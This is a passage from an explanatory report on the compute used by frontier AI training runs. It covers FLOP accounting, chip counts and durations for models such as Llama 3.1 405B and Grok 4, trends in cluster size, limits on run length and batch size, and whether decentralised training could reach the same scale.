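# The compute scale of frontier AI training runs, and whether decentralised training can match it

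## How is the size of a training run measured?

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the full process of setting those parameters. The usual measure of its size is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips carry out. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

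Frontier runs are the largest training runs of their time. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as frontier if it ranks among the ten with the most training compute at its release. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of such models, found that their training compute grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. Frontier runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for months, and until recently all the chips for a run were in one data centre.

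Decentralised training spreads one run over separate locations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two groups interested in it. Large companies, which struggle to find enough electricity in one place, can join several data centres instead. Startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research want to pool many owners' machines over the internet to build models that rival those of the large companies. Decentralised training also matters to governments, because a scattered pool of machines is much harder to oversee than a single huge data centre, which is easy to detect. Whether such a pool could match a frontier run depends mostly on quantities that follow from how training works.

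### One training step

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The work proceeds in steps:

1. A batch of text goes into the model. The arithmetic runs from the first layer to the last (the forward pass) and produces, at each position in the text, a probability for every possible next token.
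2. A comparison with the tokens that really come next gives one number for the error, the loss.
3. A second sweep, from the last layer back to the first (the backward pass), computes the gradient. This is a list with one entry per parameter, showing how that parameter should change to reduce the loss.
4. An update rule, the optimiser, moves every parameter slightly in that direction.

Then the next batch goes in. In the standard method it has to wait for the update, so the steps form a queue.

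Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published details that most developers now keep private. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them after the first 252 million tokens, and doubled them again, to 16 million, after 2.87 trillion. At those batch sizes, training on all 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 1.15 million steps, close to the 1.2 million in Meta's schedule. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but beyond the critical batch size, adding data to a batch speeds up learning very little.

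Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In reinforcement learning, one method of post-training, the model generates answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), the training step takes the same compute per token as in pretraining. Generating the answers takes additional compute. It is also slow for the amount of compute involved, because a chip can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but must generate new tokens one at a time, each with its own forward pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes this difference in its cost model. However, machines can generate answers independently of one another, and Kryś and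 colleagues consider post-training particularly well suited to loosely connected hardware.

### Two ways to count the compute

The first formula needs only the size of the model and the amount of text:

**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, derives the factor of 6 for a single layer. If the layer has *n* parameters, the forward pass requires about *n* multiplications and *n* additions per token, or 2*n* operations. The backward pass does two more calculations of that size. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, a result the previous layer needs for its own calculation, and the other finds how the loss depends on the layer's parameters. This brings the total to 6*n* operations per token. The compute for a single step is therefore 6 × parameters × tokens in the batch, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical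 Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) multiplies this by the number of steps to get the compute of a run.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. The convention, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows in its table of open models, is to count only the active parameters, those that a given token uses. For reinforcement learning, *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds a term of 2 × parameters for every token the model generates, because generation involves a forward pass but no backward pass. Generation would make up a quarter of the total if the model generated each token once and trained on it once, and far more if the developer discarded most of the answers without training on them.

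The second formula starts from the hardware:

**compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time**

The peak rate is how fast a chip could work if it never paused. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into training the model; the rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from each other. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) takes both methods from earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues and uses them to estimate the compute of published systems. An outsider can use whichever formula has known inputs, or compare the results of both if all the inputs are public.

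Llama 3.1 405B allows that check. The first formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that was then standard for this work. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, and Meta reports utilisation between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage of the run. At 40%, the cluster delivers 16,384 × 989 trillion × 0.40, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and would complete the run in 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days.

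The real run took somewhat longer. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours for this model, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips. Meta does not break down these hours, but two things could account for the gap. One is frequent hardware failure. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, and it puts productive time at just over 90%. The other is that the factor of 6 leaves out part of the work of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in its passage, because that part depends on the length of the passage as well as the number of parameters. A fuller count by NVIDIA is about 9% higher for passages of 8,192 tokens. The simple formulas can therefore be off by 10 or 15%, which hardly matters when comparing runs that differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

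Utilisation figures are easier to misread because they depend on the precision of the arithmetic. In NVIDIA's own tests on 576 H100s, this model reached 55% utilisation with 16-bit numbers and 44% with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit version was still much faster, taking 62 days per trillion tokens instead of 98, because the chip's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers. Developers use so many chips because, at 98 days per trillion tokens, 576 H100s would take more than four years to process Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens.

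### Adding up different chips

Not every run uses H100s, so analysts convert other hardware into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the chip's 16-bit rate.

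The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. Two collections of hardware with the same total can differ greatly in memory and connection speed, and Epoch AI has since introduced a separate index, for chips that run finished models, that accounts for both. This limitation is serious for decentralised training, because a thousand H100-equivalents of gaming cards in a thousand homes may do only a small fraction of the useful work of a thousand H100s in one hall, despite having the same peak speed.

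A company's total stock of chips is also a poor guide to the size of its training runs. The company uses those chips for research and for serving paying customers as well as for training, and many of them may belong to someone else. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips.

### How many chips share one model

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies compute different gradients because they process different text, so they average their gradients before the update. Every copy then makes the same change, so they all stay identical.

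For a model of Llama's size, one chip cannot hold a copy. At two bytes each, 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes, and the H100 has 80. Developers therefore add model parallelism, which divides the model itself, in one or more of these ways:

- **By layer** (pipeline parallelism). One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group the following few, and intermediate results pass down the line.
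- **Within a layer** (tensor parallelism). Several chips each hold a slice of the same layer and combine their partial results before the next layer can begin.
- **By expert** (expert parallelism), for mixture-of-experts models. Different chips hold different experts, and each token's data travels to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

Meta split each layer across 8 chips and the stack of layers into 16 stages, so 128 chips held one copy of the model. It ran 128 copies in parallel, using 16,384 chips in total.

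These methods differ greatly in how much bandwidth (data carried per second) they need between chips and how much latency (the time a signal takes to arrive) they can tolerate. Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data within every layer, many times per step, and Meta kept it inside single servers, where NVIDIA's NVLink gives each H100 900 gigabytes per second. Between servers, each chip had 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second, with a latency of up to tens of microseconds. Data parallelism tolerates delay best, so Meta gave it the longest paths through the network, and it is the natural starting point for training across separate sites.

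Chips average their gradients using an operation called all-reduce. In a common version, the chips form a ring, and each cuts its list of gradients into as many pieces as there are chips. Each chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After one trip round the ring, every chip holds the finished total for one piece. A second trip gives every chip all the finished pieces. In total, each chip sends about twice as much data as its list contains, however many chips take part.

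In Llama's training run, each step takes about six seconds at the final batch size. Each chip handles 1/128 of the model, or roughly 3.2 billion parameters. With four bytes per gradient, each chip sends about 25 gigabytes per step in a plain all-reduce. This takes half a second at 50 gigabytes per second, and much of it can overlap with computation. Over a home connection of one gigabit per second, it would take more than three minutes, even if each of the 16,384 chips had its own connection.

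Latency adds a further delay. A ring of 128 members needs 254 hops for the two trips. Inside Meta's cluster, these take around a hundredth of a second in total. Light in glass fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to cover 10,000 kilometres, so if every hop were that long, signal travel alone would take almost 13 seconds. Other patterns need fewer hops, but they can't shorten the distance between members.

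### One site, several sites, or the internet

Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by how many locations they use and how many parties contribute chips. Three of the resulting arrangements exist in practice.

| Arrangement | Who controls the chips | What connects the locations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | One company | No long-distance link needed | Grok 3 (xAI) |
| Multi-site training | One company | Usually dedicated fibre | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
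| Training over the internet | Many owners | Ordinary internet links | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralised" for training over the internet and call training across several data centres "distributed", but other writers use the two words interchangeably. A company with several data centres can lay or lease fibre between them, fill them with identical chips and trust every machine. A project on the internet has to accept the chips and connections that its participants (its peers) own, and peers may leave at any time or send false results. To cope with slow links, the copies of INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, synchronised once every 38 minutes, whereas Llama's copies synchronised every few seconds.

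### Which gap is in question

People who ask whether decentralised training can catch up with the frontier may mean in model size, model quality or training compute, and a model can match the frontier in one of these without matching it in the others. *ÜberWeb* lists two models with 8 billion parameters: DatologyAI's, trained on 1 trillion tokens with 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-8B took 36 times as much compute. A project training over the internet could produce a model with as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and still be far behind it in compute, if it trained the model on little text.

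This report compares frontier and decentralised training runs by total compute per run, which Epoch AI calls the best predictor of broad AI capabilities and which proposed regulations use for their thresholds. It is an imperfect predictor, because the same number of operations can produce a better or worse model depending on the data and the training method. In particular, a method that synchronises rarely may improve the model less per operation.

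Compute per run also excludes any compute used before the final run, such as for experiments and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, including the final run itself. Volunteers who matched the compute of a frontier run would still need hardware for experiments, or would have to rely on training recipes that others had tested and published.

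## How many chips do the largest runs use, and for how long?

In 2016, Google used 800 GPUs to train NASv3, a system that designed neural networks by trial and error. In 2024, Meta used up to 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* (Rahman, 2024) compares these two runs. The number of chips grew a little over twentyfold in eight years, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Rahman also reports that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released in December 2023, used even more chips than Llama, though precise details are missing.

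The largest runs have grown several-fold since then, while developers have published less about them. Epoch AI estimated most of the 2025 figures from satellite images, companies' remarks and costs. In the table below, "disclosed" means the developer published the figure, "reported" means someone else states it as fact, and "estimated" means an outsider inferred it from indirect evidence. All the power figures are Epoch AI estimates. A dash marks a figure not covered here.

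| Model | Released | Chips | Duration | Compute (FLOP) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASv3 (Google) | 2016 | 800 (reported) | – | – | – |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | – | 2 weeks (reported) | 3.1 × 10²³ (estimated) | 4.8 MW |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | – | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimated) | 19 MW |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | more than 16,384 (reported) | – | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (estimated) | 18 MW |
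| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | up to 16,384 (disclosed) | 78 days (from disclosed chip-hours) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (disclosed) | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | about 80,000 (estimated) | – | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (estimated) | 110 MW |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 40,000 to 100,000 (estimated) | 90 to 165 days (estimated) | 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ (estimated) | – |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, preview) | April 2025 | about 32,000 (estimated) | – | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (estimated) | 43 MW |
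| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | – | – | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (estimated) | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | up to 200,000 (estimated) | 51 days or more (estimated) | 5 × 10²⁶ (estimated) | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | – | – | less than GPT-4.5 (estimated) | – |

The chip counts for Grok 3 and Behemoth are estimates based on power draw. Epoch AI finds that the power draw per chip rises by only a few percent a year, so a run's power is a fair guide to how many chips it uses. Llama's 22 megawatts come to about 1,340 watts for each H100, including its share of the servers and cooling. If xAI and Meta also used H100s at that rate, Grok 3's 110 megawatts would supply about 80,000 chips and Behemoth's 43 megawatts about 32,000.

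Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware than about the number of operations in its training run. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another outsider's estimate. At 40% utilisation, 40,000 chips running for 90 days would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 chips running for 165 days would perform 5.6 × 10²⁶. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, because the chip count and the duration would both have to be low or both high. The chips were not all in one place. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the run.

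Grok 4's training run is the largest with a published estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. xAI trained the model at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips by March 2025. The run lasted 51 days if it used all of them throughout, or 103 days if it used half.

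These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3 and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. By the hardware formula, 246 million H100-hours yield 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP only if utilisation is 29% of the chips' 8-bit peak or 57% of their 16-bit peak, and the latter is far above the 38 to 43% that Meta achieved. With 16-bit arithmetic and Meta's utilisation, the same chip-hours yield about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is good enough for comparing Grok 4 with runs a thousand times smaller, but hardly for ranking it against GPT-4.5.

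Much of the increase over Grok 3 probably went into post-training. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3 (Palazzolo, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). If both models used the same amount of compute for pretraining, Epoch AI's two totals imply that reinforcement learning took about a third of Grok 4's compute.

The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is weaker still. Epoch AI rates its confidence in this estimate as "speculative". It reasons from an older, smaller Anthropic model, assumes that Opus 4 took more compute to train, and gives a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

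### Chips in a company, in a data centre and in a run

A company, or even a single data centre, can have far more chips than any one training run uses. In early 2025 xAI had 200,000 chips at Colossus, but Grok 3 seems to have used fewer than 100,000.

The difference used to be larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers, defined as systems on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. It estimates the performance that the largest training runs needed by dividing each run's compute by its duration and allowing for 40% utilisation. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times that performance. Part of that margin comes from rating each system at its fastest number format, since a run in 16-bit arithmetic could use at most half of an H100's 8-bit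 speed. Even so, a company with a leading cluster usually had several times more hardware in one place than its final run used.

Epoch AI concludes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. According to press reports that Epoch AI used, OpenAI spent about $3 billion that year on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving its models. Research compute came to another $2 billion, based on Epoch AI's reading of how OpenAI spread the cost over several years. At the rental prices Epoch AI assumes, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, a modest part of the $5 billion for training and research. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

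Company-wide totals are much larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents newer estimates for these five developers, also across all uses. Such estimates set an upper limit on the size of a company's largest run, but they don't show how close the run came to that limit.

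Data centres have also grown since Colossus. Epoch AI's records of planned sites list 550,000 NVIDIA chips for its successor, Colossus 2, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s because each chip does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100. Epoch AI's regularly updated dashboard, *Trends in AI*, now puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, making it the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

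### How fast the hardware has grown

Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to the 57 systems in their data that were among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, between 2019 and March 2025.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× |
| Power | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× |

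In January 2019, the largest of these systems was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research that had 27,648 chips and needed 13 megawatts of power. Six years later, Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households, and its hardware cost roughly $7 billion. Company-owned systems grew faster than public ones, at 2.7-fold a year compared with 1.9-fold.

Pilz and colleagues think the data cover only 10 to 20% of all AI supercomputer performance, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Later sites have more than kept up with the trend. Growth of 2.5-fold a year from Colossus's 200,000 chips would give somewhat under a million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026, but Colossus 2 has 1.5 million.

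Growth in power demand looks like the hardest part of this trend to sustain. If the trend continues, a leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues think the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site consumes. They expect companies to spread runs over several locations, which would reduce the demand on any one grid but not the total.

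### How fast the runs have grown

Training runs have grown faster than the clusters. Epoch AI finds that compute for frontier language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, based on the trend through the five largest models of each period. The compute of the largest run to date rose a little more slowly, at 4.2-fold a year. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-3, released five years earlier.

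In 2024 Epoch AI tested its estimates of growth in training compute by projecting forward from GPT-3 and comparing the results with later models. For GPT-4's release date, fourfold annual growth gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold gave 3 × 10²⁵, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for the model. The same calculation for Grok 4 gives 3.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the published estimate is again between the two, though nearer the lower one.

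A training run can grow by using more chips, using faster chips or running for longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using models that had been among the ten largest since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Comparing the logarithms of these rates, because the factors multiply, attributes about 40% of the growth to more chips, a third to longer runs and just over a quarter to faster chips. For the five largest models alone, the share from more chips was closer to half.

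The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute that Epoch AI measured over the same period, because some models have a figure for chips but none for duration, or the reverse. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation may also have contributed to the growth in compute. It rose by about 10% a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was so small.

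A fivefold yearly rate, the trend for language models since 2020, requires faster growth in at least one factor. Epoch AI estimates that run length grew 1.4-fold a year over that period, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The remaining 3.6-fold must then have come from more chips, faster chips and slightly better utilisation. That is well above the 2.5-fold yearly growth of the leading supercomputers, but a developer can close the difference for a while by giving a larger part of its cluster to one run, as xAI appears to have done with Grok 3.

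### Has the growth continued since Grok 4?

Each GPT model before GPT-5 probably took more compute to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had chosen to focus on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI thought the increases would probably resume with GPT-6.

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes a wider shift in the same direction. Companies were spending heavily on experiments to find better training recipes before committing to another very long pretraining run. Grok 4 showed the risk of skipping those experiments. xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly ahead of smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in assessments.

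There is little public evidence for 2026. In September of that year, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, more than a year after its release, but developers can train larger models without saying so. If the record kept growing by a factor of 4.2 to 5 each year, the largest run by October 2026 would be around 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that would take about a million H100s for 100 days, equivalent to two-thirds of Colossus 2's capacity. The hardware for such a run therefore exists, but this doesn't show that anyone has done one. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is the safer figure for comparisons, though it is more likely to be too low for the present frontier than too high.

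The number of very large runs should rise even if the largest runs stop getting larger. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### How long can a run sensibly last?

A developer can get more compute from the same chips by running them for longer. But chips and training methods improve during the run, and if it lasts too long, a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods will finish a better model on the same day.

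A simple model captures this trade-off. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline, *D*. It buys its chips on the day the run starts, *S*, and uses them until the deadline. What a dollar buys improves exponentially, at rate *g*, so waiting until *S* multiplies the chips' useful output by *e*^(*gS*). The result of the run is the time it lasts multiplied by the quality of what it started with:

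**result = (*D* − *S*) × *e*^(*gS*)**

Starting later reduces the first factor and increases the second. The best start time is where the derivative with respect to *S*, *e*^(*gS*) × [*g*(*D* − *S*) − 1], is zero. This happens when *D* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the best length for a run is 1/*g*, regardless of the budget or how far away the deadline is.

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. Together that is an improvement of about fourfold a year. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so 1/*g* is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. With a deadline two years away, the choices look like this:

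| Start of the run | Length | Improvement by then | Result, in months of work at today's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 months | 1× | 24 |
| Month 12 | 12 months | 4× | 48 |
| Month 15.3 | 8.7 months | 5.9× | 51 |
| Month 18 | 6 months | 8× | 48 |
| Month 21 | 3 months | 11.3× | 34 |

A developer that starts at once gets less than half of what it could have had by waiting 15 months. But runs of six months and of a year both come within 6% of what the best length would give, so "about nine months" is a soft limit.

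The result in this table is effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as extra hardware, while the other comparisons count only operations. If a developer ignored software and maximised raw FLOP, *g* would be just 0.30 and the best run would last 40 months.

Using unrounded inputs, Epoch AI gets a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. If frontier runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, they will reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. As a rough check, Llama's 78 days in July 2024 would grow to 8.6 months by early 2028 at that rate, which is inside the interval but later than the central date.

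Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a limit of one year instead and estimates that training runs will reach it around 2029. It gives two different intervals for that date, 2026 to 2036 and early 2028 to late 2030. The data therefore support an estimate of the late 2020s, but not one much more precise.

### Do developers really decide this way?

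Critics of the formula make two good points about hardware. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer that waits three months usually finds the same chips on sale. The formula also charges the full price of the chips to one run, although the company keeps them afterwards and uses them for the next model or rents them out. Taken to its conclusion, the second point leads to the absurd result that, under the formula, a developer able to rent any number of chips for any length of time should wait until the last moment and then rent an enormous number for a few days. Nobody can do that, partly because only so many chips can usefully work on one model.

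The critics also tested the formula on 95 past runs. The formula assumes that developers time their runs to get the best hardware, but the average run used a chip that had been on the market for two and a half years. The critics also found little sign of a trade-off between long runs and efficient chips. The longest run in the data lasted six months. They concluded that the formula does not describe how developers choose, but that a limit of this size was still plausible. Their own crude estimate of the limit, based only on past durations, was about six months for runs before 2030.

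Epoch AI doubts that modelling progress as sudden jumps instead of a smooth trend would change the conclusion much, and it argues that a company gives up the benefits of waiting whenever it buys chips. It has also dropped its earlier assumption that budgets grow with time, since developers can add newly bought chips to a run that is already under way. Under that assumption, the limit on run length had been as short as about six months.

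The objections about hardware have a limited effect, because software accounts for almost four-fifths of *g*. Removing hardware progress from the calculation raises the best run length only from 8.6 to 10.9 months. The speed of algorithmic progress is the more important uncertainty. Epoch AI puts it between twofold and sixfold a year. Without any hardware progress, the best length would be 17 months at the twofold rate and less than seven at the sixfold rate. A long run also loses less by starting early if the developer can adopt new methods partway through.

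Commercial pressure, like the formula, favours shorter runs. A company whose model spends a year in training has nothing new to sell in the meantime, and Epoch AI notes that competitive product cycles may keep runs shorter than the theoretical limit. Even if developers don't reason as the formula assumes, runs of several years look unlikely while methods improve at close to the present rate.

### Why a limit on time raises the demand for chips

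Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs, which don't require more chips. Once runs stop getting longer, the number of chips must grow faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. For example, if run length had been growing 1.4-fold a year and the number of chips 1.7-fold, the number of chips would then have to grow 1.4 × 1.7, or about 2.4-fold, a year. After three years, the developer would need 2.7 times as many chips as it would have if runs had kept getting longer.

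The supply of chips grows too slowly for this to last. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If compute per run grows fivefold a year and runs don't get longer, the largest run's share of the world's chips doubles each year. At that rate, a share of 1% today would reach 100% in less than seven years.

Frontier runs may already be taking a growing share of the world's stock of NVIDIA chips, which grows 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI gives two figures for yearly growth in the computing power behind these runs. If the growth is 2.4-fold, their share is roughly stable. If it is 3.2-fold, as Epoch's fitted trend suggests (interval 2.3 to 4.3), their share rises by more than a third each year.

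To avoid slower growth, developers can therefore build larger data centres faster, although a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Their other option is to combine the chips of several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The limit on time also applies to projects that train over the internet, so a project with too few chips has to find more rather than train for longer. With a tenth of the chips, the Llama 3.1 405B run would have taken more than two years, and the finished model would have competed with others whose developers had started much later with better methods.

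## What limits the number of chips that can work on one run?

Doubling the number of chips rarely halves the time a run takes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 chips in one stage and on 16,384 in another. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, each chip did 430 trillion useful FLOP/s in the smaller setup and 400 trillion in the larger, so doubling the chips made training 1.86 times as fast. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens in both, so each copy of the model had half as much text to process per step in the larger setup, which made it harder to keep all the chips busy.

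A 7% loss is tolerable, but it grows as developers add chips. They can offset it by enlarging the batch, though only to a limited extent.

### Why larger batches stop helping

The gradient from one batch is an estimate, because the batch is only a small sample of the text. When batches are small, doubling their size doubles the information in each step and halves the number of steps the model needs. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more text to the batch improves it little.

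The critical batch size marks the change between these two situations. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, define it with a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. Suppose a developer wants to reach a certain loss. Let *D*min be the fewest tokens that could achieve it, with very small batches, and *S*min the fewest steps, with unlimited batches. The critical batch size, *B*crit, is *D*min divided by *S*min. With batches of *B* tokens, the run needs:

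**tokens = *D*min × (1 + *B* / *B*crit)**

**steps = *S*min × (1 + *B*crit / *B*)**

| Batch size, relative to critical | Tokens, relative to minimum | Steps, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.125 | 9 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

If a developer adds chips in proportion to the batch, each step takes the same time, so the length of the run is proportional to the figures in the last column. Doubling both the chips and the batch shortens the run by 44% if the batch starts at an eighth of the critical size. If it starts at the critical size, doubling shortens the run by only 25% and raises the compute by half, because the model has to process more text to reach the same loss.

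Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras measured the critical batch size on small language models. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against training data and used it to estimate how many tokens were needed to reach a given loss. They then fitted the formula to these estimates. They found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size.

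Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, had reached nearly the same result with a different training setup and a stricter definition of critical batch size, which allows only 20% more steps than perfect scaling. The critical batch size hardly changed when they trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on the same amount of text, but it rose when they trained one model on more text. It grew as roughly the square root of the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.47, compared with the 0.46 that Bergsma and colleagues found.

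This rule also determines how many updates must run in sequence. Four times as much text allows batches twice as large, so twice as many chips can share each step, but the number of steps also doubles. To finish in the same time, a developer has to complete each step in half the time.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies the rule to a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 2,000 trillion tokens. The rule gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million updates. For the run to finish in 100 days, each update can take at most 4.8 seconds.

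Scaling the same estimate down with the square root of dataset size gives a batch of about 100 million tokens for a dataset of Llama's size, six times the batch Meta used. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used batches of up to 63 million tokens to train its V3 model. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the models in *Power Lines*, the largest of which has 3.3 billion parameters.

Developers have ways to raise the limit. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that the critical batch size increases during a run, so a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them later, as Meta did. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compares Muon, a newer optimiser, with AdamW, which Meta used for Llama. In tests on a model with a billion parameters, Muon needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss, and its advantage did not shrink as batches grew.

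Training a smaller model on more text also helps, because the extra text raises the critical batch size and the smaller model makes each step shorter. Bergsma and colleagues found that such models can reach a given loss sooner but need more compute to do so.

### When moving data takes longer than the arithmetic

Chips also lose time moving numbers. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations a second with 8-bit numbers, but its memory supplies only 3.35 trillion bytes a second. To avoid waiting for memory, the chip has to do about 300 of these operations for each byte it moves.

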